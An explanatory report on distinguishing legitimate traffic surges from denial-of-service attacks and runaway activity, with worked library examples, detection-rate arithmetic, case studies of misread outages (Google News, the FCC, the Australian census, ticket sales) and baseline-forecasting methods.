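# Telling Legitimate Traffic Surges from Attacks and Runaway Activity

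## What a traffic monitor sees, and what it cannot see

Traffic monitoring means counting the activity that reaches a system, such as website requests, network messages or emergency department visits, and comparing each count with a forecast. Website operators monitor traffic to keep their servers running, network engineers to find faults and intrusions, and public-health departments to catch outbreaks early. The same methods apply to large populations of AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions on their own, such as browsing, messaging or running code.

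A surge is a rise in activity well above the forecast for that time, whatever its cause. Many legitimate users may have arrived at once, an attacker may be flooding the system, or the activity may be triggering more of itself. Operators need to know which, because the remedies differ. *Modelling Web-server Flash Events* (Bhatia, Mohay and colleagues, 2012) points out that operators respond to an attack by filtering out the malicious traffic and to a crowd by adding capacity. An operator who mistakes one for the other either turns away real visitors or pays for capacity to serve an attacker.

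### Counts, baselines, thresholds and alarms

Web traffic is usually counted in requests, messages in which a browser asks a server for one item, such as a page, a picture or a search result. One click can set off many requests, so the number of requests is a poor measure of the number of people. *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks* (Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich, 2002) reports 13 million requests from about 54,000 client addresses, or some 240 each, in one day's log from a site that let viewers play along with a television show. Counting addresses doesn't give the number of people either, since a whole office can share one. The measured size of a surge also depends on the counting interval. Bhatia and colleagues put the traffic for a 1998 World Cup semi-final at nearly twelve times normal when counted by the minute and about eight and a half times normal when counted by the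 hour.

Suppose a county library's online catalogue receives about 600 requests a minute at ten on a weekday morning, and between 480 and 720 at that hour on most weekdays. These figures, a forecast of normal volume and its spread, are the baseline. The library's staff have set the threshold, the count above which the monitor raises an alarm, at 1,000 requests a minute. The alarm is a text message to whoever is on duty. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2007, notes that such notifications typically carry only basic information, so the person who gets one has to look up the rest.

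### Three causes, one curve

One Tuesday the library's count is 600 at 10:00, 1,070 at 10:05, 1,900 at 10:10, 3,370 at 10:15 and 6,000 at 10:20. The alarm goes out at 10:05. Any of the following three accounts of that morning would produce those numbers.

A flash event is a surge of legitimate requests from many people who want the same thing at once. Suppose a radio presenter tells listeners that the library has put scans of old flood photographs online. By 10:20 an extra 900 people a minute are opening the page, and each visit triggers six requests. Some flash events are predictable, such as those caused by a football match or a product launch. Others follow unexpected news. After Steve Jobs died in October 2011, the Wikipedia traffic that Bhatia and colleagues tracked (presumably for the article about him) rose from about 1,800 hits an hour to more than a million. They also describe "secondary"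 flash events, in which readers of a popular site follow a link to a small one.

A flash event is also called a flash crowd, after Larry Niven's science fiction novella "Flash Crowd". In the story, cheap teleportation booths let tens of thousands of people, including thieves, jump to the scene of anything interesting as soon as it reaches the news. A former police chief in the story, quoted by Word Spy, says, "We call them flash crowds, and we watch for them." The novella first appeared in 1973 in *Three Trips in Time and Space*, an anthology edited by Robert Silverberg and published by Hawthorn, as the Locus index of science fiction shows. Word Spy and Jung and colleagues date it to 1971, and the latter's reference list gives that year for a Niven collection that also came out in 1973. Both Jung and colleagues and Bhatia and colleagues wrongly describe the story as being about people travelling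 back in time, perhaps because of the anthology's title. The earliest use for computer networks that Word Spy found is from November 1993, when the founder of the internet service Panix used the phrase in *The New York Times*.

Suppose instead that someone with a grudge rents 2,700 hijacked computers and switches them on in growing batches. Each sends the catalogue two searches a minute, which again makes 5,400 extra requests a minute. This is a denial-of-service attack, a deliberate attempt to stop others using a service, often by flooding it with traffic. When the traffic comes from many machines, it is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

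In the last version, no new readers have turned up. A backup job slowed the server at ten o'clock, and a fault in the library's phone app makes it keep repeating a request when an answer takes too long. The repeats slow the server further, so more phones start repeating their requests. By 10:20 readers are still making only 600 requests a minute, but the app has repeated each one nine times. This is runaway activity, an unintended surge that mostly feeds itself, with each action triggering more. *Internet Denial-of-Service Considerations* (Handley and Rescorla, 2006) describes a mechanism that makes such loops worse. Past the point of saturation, many systems do less useful work as load increases, because they spend their time handling incoming packets that they will never process.

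The clause about intention in that definition separates runaway activity from attacks. The Code Red worm of 2001 spread from one web server to the next, so its traffic generated more traffic, but it counts as an attack because somebody wrote it to do that. Attacks and runaway activity together make up the pathological surges, which a detector should catch.

The three mornings share more than their totals. Bhatia and colleagues model the rising part of a flash event by assuming that the request rate grows in proportion to its current size, as news does when each person who hears it may pass it on. That gives

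R(t) = Rₙ · e^(α(t − t₀)), with α = ln(A) / (t_f − t₀),

where Rₙ is the normal rate, t₀ the start of the rise, t_f the moment of the peak, and A the peak rate divided by the normal one. For the library A is 10 and the rise lasts 20 minutes, so α is about 0.115 a minute and the count doubles every six minutes. A faulty app whose repeats breed repeats grows by the same law, and an attacker can produce it by choosing when to switch machines on. Whoever fits the curve gets 0.115 each time.

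How steeply traffic rises can help tell an attack from a crowd, but not reliably. Bhatia and colleagues found that a recorded attack from 2007 climbed over minutes, while the flash events they studied took hours. They note that this holds only if the attack is not imitating a crowd. Kandula, Katabi and colleagues reported in *Botz-4-Sale* (2005) that attackers were already moving from plain floods to requests that copy the browsing of many ordinary visitors, so a gradual rise rules out little beyond a crude flood. Crowds can also arrive quickly. When Chile put its 1999 presidential election results online, the request rate reached half its eventual peak within about forty seconds, according to Jung and colleagues.

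Handley and Rescorla argue that, in principle, no one can distinguish a sufficiently subtle attack from a flash crowd. They still see value in defence, because subtle attacks usually require more resources to launch than crude ones, so a defender gains something by forcing attackers to be subtle.

### Unusual, harmful, illegitimate

Talk about surges tends to run three questions together. Is the volume unusual? Is it doing harm? Are the requests illegitimate? A count and a baseline answer the question about volume and neither of the others. To find out about harm someone has to look at the server, at its response times, its errors and its free memory. Legitimacy depends on what the senders are trying to do, and Jung and colleagues, who make it the essential difference between a crowd and an attack, concede at once that this "does not help in distinguishing between the two automatically".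 (Their 2002 study went on to look for differences in behaviour that a server could measure.)

Legitimate traffic can be extraordinarily heavy and do severe harm. On 11 September 2001, so many people went to CNN and MSNBC for news that the sites' availability fell close to zero within minutes. Harm can also start long before a site goes down. Bhatia and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate from 2006 that an extra tenth of a second in response time costs about 1% of sales.

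An attack can also do damage while traffic volume stays normal. The "ping of death", which became widely known in 1996, crashed many popular operating systems with a single packet whose fragments added up to more than the 65,535 bytes that the protocol allows. Handley and Rescorla describe another attack that needs almost no traffic. Many login systems lock an account after a few wrong passwords, so anyone who can guess a user's ID can lock that user out. Someone who sent the library five wrong PINs for each of a hundred cards would lock out a hundred readers with 500 requests. The catalogue normally gets more requests than that in a minute, so no threshold on total volume would catch the attack.

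Some spikes are unusual but harmless. At three in the morning the library expects about 30 requests a minute, but one night it gets 400 because a search engine is indexing the catalogue. The server has plenty of room, so the staff only need to note the cause. If the 400 requests came from somebody testing a handful of hijacked machines, they would still do no harm that night, but the staff would want to know, since such probing can precede a real attack.

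Traffic sent by people is not always legitimate. Bhatia and colleagues mention attacks by coordinated "hacktivists" such as Anonymous, in which the flood came from willing people and not from compromised machines. The faulty app is also hard to classify, because every repeat comes from the phone of a genuine reader with a genuine request, yet nobody wants the repeats, including the reader. An attack can also arrive during a flash event, and the operator then has to judge each sender separately instead of the surge as a whole.

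Handley and Rescorla list failed links, flash crowds and misconfigured bots among the non-malicious causes of overload, and they argue that the overall goal should be robustness to every form of overload. This seems like good advice for system designers, because it treats limiting the harm as more urgent than identifying the cause. It is less useful to an operator on duty whose server can answer only some requests and who must decide whose requests to drop.

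### Four rates

Any rule for raising alarms will raise some false alarms and miss some real problems, and four numbers describe how many. Suppose the library's staff take 200 separate hours from last year's logs, work out by hand what happened in each, and note whether the monitor raised an alarm.

| | Attack or runaway activity | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| No alarm | 4 | 152 | 156 |
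| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

- The detection rate is the share of pathological cases that raise an alarm: 36 of 40, or 90%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm: 8 of 160, or 5%. "Harmless" is shorthand here for "neither attack nor runaway activity". An hour in which a welcome crowd brought the server down still goes in that column.
- The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are pathological, before anyone applies a test: 40 of 200, or 20%.
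- Precision is the share of alarms that are true: 36 of 44, or about 82%.

Detection rate and precision are easy to confuse because both have the 36 true alarms as their numerator. An auditor who wants to know how many attacks the monitor misses needs the detection rate, while someone responding to an alarm needs the precision, which is the chance that the alarm is real. Precision also depends on the base rate of attacks, which the staff set by choosing which hours to review. Attacks are much rarer in live traffic, so the same monitor would have a lower precision there.

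The detection rate and the false alarm rate rise and fall together. Lowering the threshold to 800 will let the monitor catch some of the four cases it missed, but it will also cause more false alarms. The NIST guide calls this adjustment tuning, and says that many organisations deliberately accept more false alarms in order to miss less, which takes up more of their analysts' time. A vendor can therefore quote a high detection rate from one setting and a low false alarm rate from another. NIST (2003), in a bulletin on measuring intrusion detectors, warns testers to use the same configuration to measure both rates. It adds that the detection rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers include. It also reports that most detectors that read network traffic begin to drop packets as volume rises, and beyond some level stop detecting anything. A rate measured in light traffic may therefore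 not hold during a surge.

### The order of work

Judging a morning like the library's, or a product that claims to do so, takes several steps that depend on one another. The operator first needs a forecast of normal volume that accounts for seasons and known events, because "unusual" means nothing without one. The next step is to set a threshold, which is harder than the library's round 1,000 suggests because healthy traffic is bursty too. With a threshold and a base rate, the operator can work out how many of the alarms will be true, and so how much attention each one deserves. Only then is it worth looking beyond the count at who is sending the requests, what they ask for, and whether the activity is triggering more of itself. The server may fail before the operator has those answers, so the operator also needs a response that does tolerable damage whatever the cause. Someone should test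 the whole arrangement on surges with known causes before anyone relies on it.

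## Surges that were misread, from Michael Jackson's death to ticket sales

Few surges have a known cause, because establishing one can take many months of investigation and often nobody investigates. In the cases below, somebody close to a struggling site named a cause long before any outsider could check it. Google corrected itself within a day. The US Federal Communications Commission blamed attackers for a surge that its own watchdog later found came mostly from legitimate visitors. Australia's statistics bureau correctly blamed attackers, though some people suspected legitimate visitors. For the ticket sales, the published evidence does not show how much of the traffic came from fans.

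### Google News, June 2009

On 25 June 2009 people around the world searched for news of Michael Jackson's admission to hospital and then of his death. techpartner.news' *Google mistook MJ searches for net attack* cites a blog post by RJ Pittman, a product director at Google, for the timing. Search volume began to rise at around 2 p.m. Pacific time, "skyrocketed" by 3 p.m. and levelled off at about 8 p.m. Google News treated the spike as an automated attack, and for about 25 minutes some people searching there got a page headed "We're sorry" before they could reach any articles. According to AFP's *Google News mistakes Jackson queries for attack* (2009), they read that their query resembled automated requests from a virus or spyware, and they had to copy out some distorted characters to continue.

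Pittman's only explanation for the mistake was that the spike was "so big". He had little motive to invent an error by his own company, and events elsewhere that day support his account. Yahoo said that the news area of its front page received five times its normal traffic, and an attack on Google News would not explain why Yahoo's readers were clicking on the same story. AOL's instant messaging service also went down for about 40 minutes, and the *Los Angeles Times* site crashed soon after it broke the news of the death.

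The mistake did limited damage because Google gave suspicious visitors a test instead of blocking them, and a person could pass it in a few seconds.

### The FCC's comment system, May 2017

In the spring of 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, proposed to undo its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. It asked for public comments through its website, the Electronic Comment Filing System. On 7 May the comedian John Oliver criticised the plan on his HBO programme *Last Week Tonight* and urged viewers to send in comments. The segment aired at around 11 p.m., according to Nextgov's *FCC IG Says the Alleged Net Neutrality DDoS Attack Never Happened* (2018), and traffic to the comment system rose sharply at around 11:30.

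The FCC's inspector general later put normal traffic at about 172 gigabytes a day. Between 7 and 8 May the site served about 4.5 terabytes, which the inspector general's report, as quoted by InsideSources, called a rise of 3,116%. A rise of that size would be about 32 times normal, but 4.5 terabytes is about 26 times 172 gigabytes, so the report probably used two different measures of normal. Early on 8 May the system became unavailable to commenters.

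That afternoon the FCC announced, in a statement from its chief information officer, David Bray, that its analysis had revealed "multiple distributed denial-of-service attacks" by outsiders who were not trying to file comments. In an email that day, which Federal Times (2018) quotes, Bray wrote that he was "99.9% confident" that outsiders were deliberately tying up the server. He knew about Oliver's broadcast by then and argued that the video had "triggered the trolls".

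Bray relied mainly on two observations, that many requests were not followed by a comment and that many came from cloud providers, which rent out computing power, instead of from home connections. In a later defence, which appears in the Benton Institute's *FCC's Former-CIO Responds to DDoS Attack Claims*, he put the load at 35,000 requests a minute, compared with 90,000 comments in the first half of the day. These requests went to the system's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it data directly.

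Neither observation distinguishes an attack from a crowd. Even if the rate had held at 35,000 a minute for all twelve hours, there would have been 280 requests per comment, not far above the about 240 per address in the television-show log that Jung and colleagues studied. The comparison is loose, because their log included pictures and pages, while Bray was counting API requests. But people who cannot get through to a failing site also send requests without leaving comments, so a crowd would also produce a lopsided ratio once the system had begun to fail.

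The cloud addresses are not much better as evidence of an attack. NPSTC's *FCC* (2017), a post on the blog of a US public-safety telecommunications council, reports the answers Bray gave to two senators that June. He called the event a "non-traditional" attack on the API, but he also explained that automated programs normally use the API to file comments in bulk. Some automated traffic was therefore legitimate. The most suspicious detail he gave was that he believed single addresses had requested several access keys, which got round a limit on requests per key. An attacker could have done this to evade the limit, but so could a bulk filer trying to submit comments faster.

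The inspector general opened a full investigation in June 2017 and published the result in August 2018. Investigators asked for the analysis behind the FCC's announcement and learned that there wasn't one. Logs were "not readily available", so the investigators had to rely on other evidence.

Part of the evidence was timing. The FCC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2018) records that the programme tweeted a link to the comment page at about 11:30 p.m. and uploaded material at about 2:30 a.m. Nextgov identifies the upload as the episode, posted on YouTube, and reports that the rises in traffic corresponded to the tweet and the posting. This pattern fits a crowd more naturally, because traffic rose each time viewers had a new way to find the link. Timing alone cannot refute Bray, however, since trolls could also have followed Oliver's broadcast.

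The investigators also looked for signs of coordination, such as identical requests, identical user-agents (the labels browsers use to identify themselves to a site) and large waves of simultaneous activity, according to PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen*. They found no evidence of coordination, and the FBI told them that it had no intelligence of a coordinated attack. An innocent crowd can also produce waves, because a broadcast sends viewers to the same page at the same moment, and a careful attacker can vary the requests and user-agents. Still, this was a reasonable test of the FCC's claim of a crude bombardment from outside.

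Gizmodo's *Here's the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack* describes an interview in which a security contractor who had been in a position to evaluate the traffic told investigators that most of it was a "flash traffic" burst, made worse by flaws in the system's design. The inspector general reached the same view. Investigators found a small amount of anomalous activity and could not entirely rule out individual denial-of-service attempts, but they judged these far too small to have measurably slowed the system.

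Later tests of the system's capacity most directly support that conclusion. GAO's *Information Security* (2020), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog agency, reports that in June 2017 the FCC simulated users until the comment system failed. It became unstable at 500 simultaneous users, even though the FCC had already added virtual servers in May. After further work, it could handle more than 3,000 by December. The disruption of 8 May came on a day with a peak of about 249,000 comments, while on 12 July the improved system accepted at least 1.4 million without a reported disruption. A national television audience could easily have put 500 people on the site at once, which would explain the failure without an attack.

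Some doubts remain. The inspector general never interviewed Bray, according to a statement that a friend gave Gizmodo on his behalf, and InsideSources concluded that the cause was still unclear. GAO found that FCC technicians assessed the question in July 2017 by looking for foreign addresses, dropped comments, duplicate submissions and traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked machines). The technicians concluded that the FCC lacked the information and tools to say whether anyone had acted maliciously. Foreign addresses and duplicates would have been weak evidence anyway, since the system was designed to accept comments from any source and regularly accepted duplicates. These gaps justify the inspector general's refusal to rule out every attempt, but they don't support the FCC's original claim, which needed positive evidence of a large attack.

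The FCC's media relations office knew about the broadcast beforehand but didn't tell the staff who ran the website. A representative of the programme had emailed the office to say that the programme planned to cover net neutrality, and the office decided not to reply. A contractor who advised the IT group told investigators that Bray was "furious" when he found out. The inspector general thought that with notice the group might have been able to prevent the failure or make it less severe.

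### The Australian census, August 2016

Nine months earlier, another government website had failed on a night when officials expected millions of visitors. Australia held its census on 9 August 2016 and for the first time asked most households to answer online. The site went down at 7:33 p.m. and stayed closed for most of two days. The Australian Bureau of Statistics blamed denial-of-service attacks. Lifehacker Australia raised the obvious alternative, that the bureau had not prepared for the number of visitors and was too embarrassed to admit it.

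The attacks were real. *The conduct of the 2016 census*, an Australian Senate committee report, describes four that day. Two in the morning caused very short outages, and the site repelled one in the afternoon. The fourth began at 7:28 p.m. and opened so many new sessions that a router on one of the site's two internet connections ran out of memory.

The crowd was large but no larger than forecast. At about 7 p.m. the site was processing 7,167 forms a minute, or about 119 a second, and demand was growing as the bureau had modelled. According to a written answer published by the Parliament of Australia, the site was rated for 250 submissions a second, and testing showed it could handle one and a half times the expected load. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *2016 Census Overview* also says that people filling in forms did not cause the failure. The bureau had an interest in saying so,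 but the committee's figures support the claim.

The traffic's routes also point to an attack. Only people in Australia on census night had to complete the form, so few legitimate requests should have come from overseas. IBM, which ran the site, traced the flood to a link through Singapore, whose operator recorded a peak of 563 megabits a second. IBM also reported that when it shut the affected connection, the attack traffic dropped at once and the application behaved normally again. Australian households would have shifted to the remaining connection and kept filling in forms. Nextgen, the internet provider for the affected connection, disputed details of IBM's account and told the committee that both connections showed attack traffic.

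The attack was also small. The committee put it at about 1.5 gigabits a second. Alastair MacGibbon, the prime minister's special adviser on cyber security, who reviewed the failure, put it at about 3 and compared it with the 100-gigabit attacks that he said companies faced every day (iTnews, *Geoblocking wasn't enough to secure Census*). The day after the attack, the minister had called it a "large scale" attempt (Australian Treasury, 2016). The government was right about the cause but wrong about the size, which matters because a properly protected site would have withstood it.

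IBM staff misread a different signal during the attack, when their monitoring dashboard showed an apparent spike in data leaving the site. Some of them feared that an intruder was stealing census records. The spike appeared because the dashboard treated every reading as covering 60 seconds, but under the strain of the attack the readings had begun to cover longer, varying periods. If a system sends out a steady 50 megabytes a minute and one reading covers five minutes, a dashboard that treats it as one minute shows 250 megabytes a minute.

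A configuration mistake made the outage worse. When IBM restarted its routers to clear the problem, the one on the healthy connection failed to reload its settings, which left only the connection under attack. IBM had the system working again about three hours after it failed, but the bureau chose to keep the site closed, partly because it did not yet understand the apparent leak. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, later found that nobody had gained access to personal information. The inbound surge was an attack, as claimed, but the outbound surge never happened. MacGibbon held that the attack, the router fault and the misreading were all necessary for the long closure.

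### Taylor Swift tickets, November 2022

A concert ticket sale can attract fans and an attack at the same time. Resellers use bots, programs that act as customers, to buy tickets faster than people can. In November 2022, Ticketmaster opened a presale for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour to fans who had registered for an access code. The site slowed down badly, and the company later cancelled the sale of the remaining tickets.

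Ticketmaster reported 3.5 billion requests, which it called four times its previous peak, and blamed both "bot attacks" and fans who turned up without codes. In January 2023 Joe Berchtold, president of its parent company Live Nation, told a Senate committee that bot traffic had been three times the company's previous record. He said that bots had also gone after the servers that handled access codes, for the first time in 400 such sales. CyberScoop's *Live Nation blames bots and an 'attack' for Taylor Swift fiasco* notes that it was unclear whether he meant a flood of traffic or some other kind of attack. The company did not answer CyberScoop's questions.

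The company's own multiples imply that fans sent at least a quarter of the requests in November. Total traffic was four times its previous record of roughly 875 million requests. Bot traffic was three times its own previous record, which cannot have been higher than the record for all traffic. Bots therefore sent at most three times 875 million requests, and fans sent at least the remaining 875 million, as many as fans and bots together had sent during the busiest previous sale. This calculation assumes that the company measured both multiples in the same way, and its statements don't define either.

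Live Nation had reason to emphasize the bots, because the hearing was about whether it faced enough competition, and a site that failed under its own customers' traffic would have strengthened the case against it. But Capelouto reported for Semafor that days after the failure, the company's chairman, Greg Maffei, had partly blamed Swift's popularity. Senator Marsha Blackburn told the hearing that Berchtold had admitted to her the day before that the company had trouble telling a bot attack from a consumer. If so, the claim that bot traffic had tripled deserves little confidence, because counting bots requires telling them apart from consumers.

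The company reported the attack to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the FBI. In September 2025 the FTC sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster, alleging among other things that they had knowingly let ticket brokers exceed purchase limits and had profited from the resale. The allegations concern brokers' purchases, not who sent the 3.5 billion requests, but they do bear on Ticketmaster's credibility when it presents itself purely as the bots' victim.

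### Three ticket sales in autumn 2026

Hypebot's *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts Are Getting Canceled* (2026) describes three disrupted ticket sales in autumn 2026 that again involved bots. Country singer Garth Brooks had added a matinee in Kansas City because demand for his two evening shows had left fans without tickets. When it went on sale through the ticketing company AXS on 23 October, more than 90,000 users joined the queue. Brooks's team said most were bots, which were holding seats across the floor and lower bowl so that real buyers could not get them. AXS and the venue stopped the sale, and Brooks cancelled the matinee.

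Brooks had added the show because so many fans had missed out, so the size of the queue does little to support the team's claim. The held seats are better evidence because a fan who gets a good seat usually pays for it. A large block of seats that accounts reserved but never bought would look odd, and AXS could check its records for one. Hypebot attributes the story to Brooks's team and doesn't break the queue down into fans and bots.

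Five days later the British singer Sam Fender postponed a presale for two stadium shows in Newcastle. His team described a sophisticated bot attack on the ticketing company Gigantic. Gigantic, which held the logs, said in a statement quoted by VICE that it had seen an "unusually high volume of suspicious activity", stopped the presale and blocked the malicious traffic. Both Fender's team and Gigantic had a stake in the failed sale, and in its statement Gigantic gave no figures and did not explain what made the activity suspicious.

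The singer RAYE reported that scalpers with AI bots had flooded the registrations for her concert at the Royal Albert Hall in London. About 1.8 million registrations came in for some 5,000 places, or 360 for each place. This ratio doesn't measure bots, because registering for a presale commits nobody to buying a ticket. Casual fans therefore have good reason to register, and one person may do so with several email addresses. Unlike with a live queue, the organiser can go through a registration list before the sale, looking for batches of similar addresses or accounts created within seconds of each other. The results would be much better evidence than the total.

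### The two errors and the owner's word

When Google News mistook a crowd for an attack, readers had to go through an annoying extra step. When the FCC made the same mistake, it publicly blamed hostile outsiders for a failure caused mainly by citizens trying to take part in a consultation, and it repeated the claim to senators. If technicians had acted on Bray's theory and blocked every request from a cloud provider, they would probably have shut out organisations that were filing comments in bulk for their members.

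If the Australian bureau had made the opposite error and accepted the sceptics' explanation, the natural response would have been to add capacity for processing forms, which it already had to spare. The flood had exhausted a router's memory, so the remedy was to block the traffic before it reached the router.

Avoiding false alarms can leave a site open to real attacks. Before the census, IBM turned down Nextgen's offer of protection against denial-of-service attacks. IBM told the Senate committee that the product needed four weeks to learn normal traffic, and that traffic in the weeks before a census looks nothing like traffic on census night. It also worried that the product might mistake the census peak for an attack. The worry was reasonable, since Google News had mistaken a surge for an attack seven years earlier. IBM relied instead on blocking traffic from abroad, which could not mistake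 Australian households for attackers. But this left the site with only one line of defence, and the fourth attack got past it.

The first explanation of an outage usually comes from the site's owner, who has a motive to blame attackers rather than a crowd, because it is better to look like a victim than to look unprepared. Stuart Madnick, a professor of information technology at MIT, told InsideSources that FCC executives might have been flustered and blurted out a theory, or might have blamed an attack to deflect criticism, which he thought very likely. But he also found the choice odd, since an attack was bad publicity for an agency that regulates the internet. According to FedScoop's *FCC's IG, Pai slam ex-CIO Bray for 'inaccurate information'*, Bray had also changed his explanation of an earlier crash, which followed another Oliver segment in 2014. He first attributed it to weaknesses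 in old systems that he meant to overhaul, and later told reporters that it was an attack.

Having a motive to blame attackers doesn't make the claim false. The Australian bureau had as much reason to blame them as the FCC did, and it was right. The larger problem is that owners often don't know whether they were attacked. They are watching a system as it fails, and their monitoring tools may be failing too, as IBM's dashboard did. They may not have kept the records that would settle the matter, which was the FCC's position. As long as only they hold the records that do exist, nobody else can correct them.

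In the cases that investigators resolved, much of the useful evidence came from people other than the site's owner. A contractor had watched the FCC's traffic, and a network company had measured the flood coming through Singapore during the census. After the census failure, Senator Scott Ludlam asked the government to publish enough detail for others to verify the attack. Without exposing any customer, ticketing companies could meet the same request by publishing how many accounts held seats without paying, how many requests each account made, what share of the traffic their filters stopped, and what rule the filters used.

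## Forecasting normal volume, with seasons and known events

Before the Australian census, IBM objected that a product trained on ordinary weeks would not have learned what census night looked like. The same problem applies in some form to every monitor that forecasts from past counts. Those counts follow daily and weekly patterns, drift up or down over the months, and contain old surges, some perhaps unexplained. To build a baseline, an operator chooses what to count and how often, removes the daily and weekly patterns, allows for growth, and estimates how far ordinary counts differ from the forecast. Holidays, broadcasts and sales need separate treatment because the weekly pattern doesn't predict them.

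### Choosing what to count, and how often

The library could count all requests, or only searches, logins or visits to a single page. Logins follow the number of readers more closely than requests do. Narrow counts also reveal surges that a total hides. Fifty extra requests a minute to the login page might be ten times that page's usual traffic, but they would go unnoticed in a total of 600 a minute that routinely varies by 120 either way. *Application of Forecasting Techniques and Control Charts for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, which tested several detectors on an internet provider's backbone network, reports good results when the settings suited the data. It found that the choice of measurements and parts of the traffic to monitor mainly determined whether the operator would care about the anomalies.

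Very narrow counts contain too little data to forecast. *Time-Series Foundation Models for ISP Traffic Forecasting* (Liu, Farkiani and Crowley, 2025) used 40 weeks of records from the Czech research network. For whole institutions, 78% of readings were missing at ten-minute intervals, mostly because no traffic was being sent, and 22% were missing at hourly intervals. For individual addresses, over 99% were missing at both interval lengths.

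Longer intervals fill the gaps but hide short surges. A flood that multiplies traffic by ten for two minutes raises the hourly count by only 30%. Since storage is cheap, a site can keep both per-minute and hourly counts, each with its own baseline.

### The same hour in past weeks

The simplest forecast for nine o'clock this Monday comes from the counts at nine o'clock on earlier Mondays:

forecast(t) = median of y(t − 1 week), y(t − 2 weeks), …, y(t − k weeks)

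where y is the count and k is the number of past weeks the operator keeps. Some operators use the mean instead of the median. Either way the daily and weekly cycles drop out in one step, and anybody can check the result by hand.

The method lags behind growth. An eight-week window is centred four and a half weeks ago, so if traffic grows by 2% a week, an ordinary reading will be about 9% above the forecast. Scaling up each old count by the growth since then corrects this, provided the growth is real. Clock changes also cause errors if the log uses universal time, because the morning rush moves to a different hour twice a year. For some weeks afterwards, the monitor compares the rush with past counts from an hour that used to be quiet.

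The spread is harder to estimate than the forecast. Suppose that between 09:00 and 10:00 on the past eight Mondays the library counted 980, 1,010, 1,020, 995, 1,005, 2,400, 1,015 and 990 logins, and nobody knows why the sixth count was so high. The traditional threshold is the mean plus three standard deviations, which only about one reading in 740 exceeds on a bell curve. The alternative is to use the median as the centre and the median absolute deviation (MAD) as the spread, because a single extreme value hardly changes either. The MAD is the median of the counts' distances from their own median. Here the MAD is 12.5, and multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.

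| | Centre | Spread | Centre plus three spreads | A reading of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 1,177 | 494 | 2,660 | No alarm |
| Median and scaled MAD | 1,007.5 | 18.5 | 1,063 | Alarm |

This Monday's 1,500 logins are about 50% above any normal Monday, yet they fall below the mean-based threshold. The one surge raised the mean by about 175 and multiplied the standard deviation by more than thirty. When one of eight otherwise steady counts is an outlier, the threshold exceeds that outlier by about 19% of its excess over normal, whatever its size. If the sixth Monday was an attack, the attacker could repeat it at full strength and stay 260 logins under the threshold. The threshold falls below the old surge only with eleven or more weeks of history, and at eleven, just barely.

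The median-based threshold has the opposite weakness. Eight counts give only a rough estimate of the spread, and these happen to lie very close together. If about 1,000 readers an hour logged in independently of one another, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), nearly twice the 18.5 in the table. The threshold of 1,063 would then be only about 1.75 standard deviations above the forecast, and one harmless Monday in 25 would cross it. A monitor with equally tight thresholds for all 168 hours of the week would raise about seven false alarms a week, and more if traffic is burstier than independent arrivals, as it usually is. If more than half of the past counts are identical, as easily happens overnight on a quiet page, the MAD is zero and any increase sets off an alarm.

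Setting a minimum spread solves most of this problem. If the library keeps the spread at or above the square root of the forecast, the threshold rises to about 1,103, and the reading of 1,500 still triggers an alarm.

Both thresholds are the same whatever caused the 2,400. The median gives that value little weight, which is right if it came from an attack. But if it came from the opening of registration for a children's reading scheme, it will happen again, and the staff should record it as an event instead of discarding it.

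### Removing the cycle and testing what remains

The library uses only eight numbers for each hour, which wastes most of its data, because the volume at nine on Tuesday also helps estimate normal volume at nine on Monday. Twitter's engineers published a method in 2014 that uses the whole series, and *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal, 2017) describes it in detail.

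It starts by estimating the seasonal component, the part of each count that repeats every cycle. For this it uses a version of STL, a procedure that groups the readings by their position in the cycle and smooths each group. It then subtracts that component and the median of the whole series:

residual(t) = y(t) − seasonal(t) − median(y)

The residuals form roughly a single hump around zero, which suits an outlier test called the extreme Studentized deviate. The test finds the residual farthest from the centre, divides its distance by the spread, and compares the result with a critical value. It then removes that residual, recalculates and repeats, up to a maximum number of outliers chosen beforehand. The number of anomalies equals the number of the last round in which the result exceeded the critical value. The test continues even after a round falls short, so that one outlier cannot conceal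 the rest. The hybrid version that Twitter deployed uses the median as the centre and the MAD as the spread.

Subtracting the cycle matters most for surges at quiet times. When the search engine indexed the library's catalogue at three in the morning, traffic was clearly high for that hour but well below the ordinary daytime level, so a three-standard-deviation rule over the whole day would have missed it. Twitter's engineers found that the rule missed such anomalies in their own data, and that moving averages smoothed most of them away.

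They also found that a surge can easily corrupt a baseline. Their first version subtracted a trend that followed the data closely, as standard STL does. During a long surge the trend rose too, and subtracting it produced dips that weren't in the original counts. Replacing the trend with the median stopped this. On one badly disturbed series, the hybrid test flagged 29.68% of the readings as anomalous, while the version using means and standard deviations flagged 1.11%.

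The method's measured accuracy depended on the test. When the engineers added artificial surges to smoothed copies of real data, every alarm was true and the hybrid caught 97% of the anomalous readings at the setting Twitter used. This test was easy because smoothing had removed the ordinary fluctuations that cause false alarms. On ten real business series, such as tweets per minute, average precision was 43% and the detection rate was 69%. Thresholds chosen by capacity engineers determined which anomalies counted as real. This second test was arguably too harsh, because it counted every off-peak anomaly as a false alarm.

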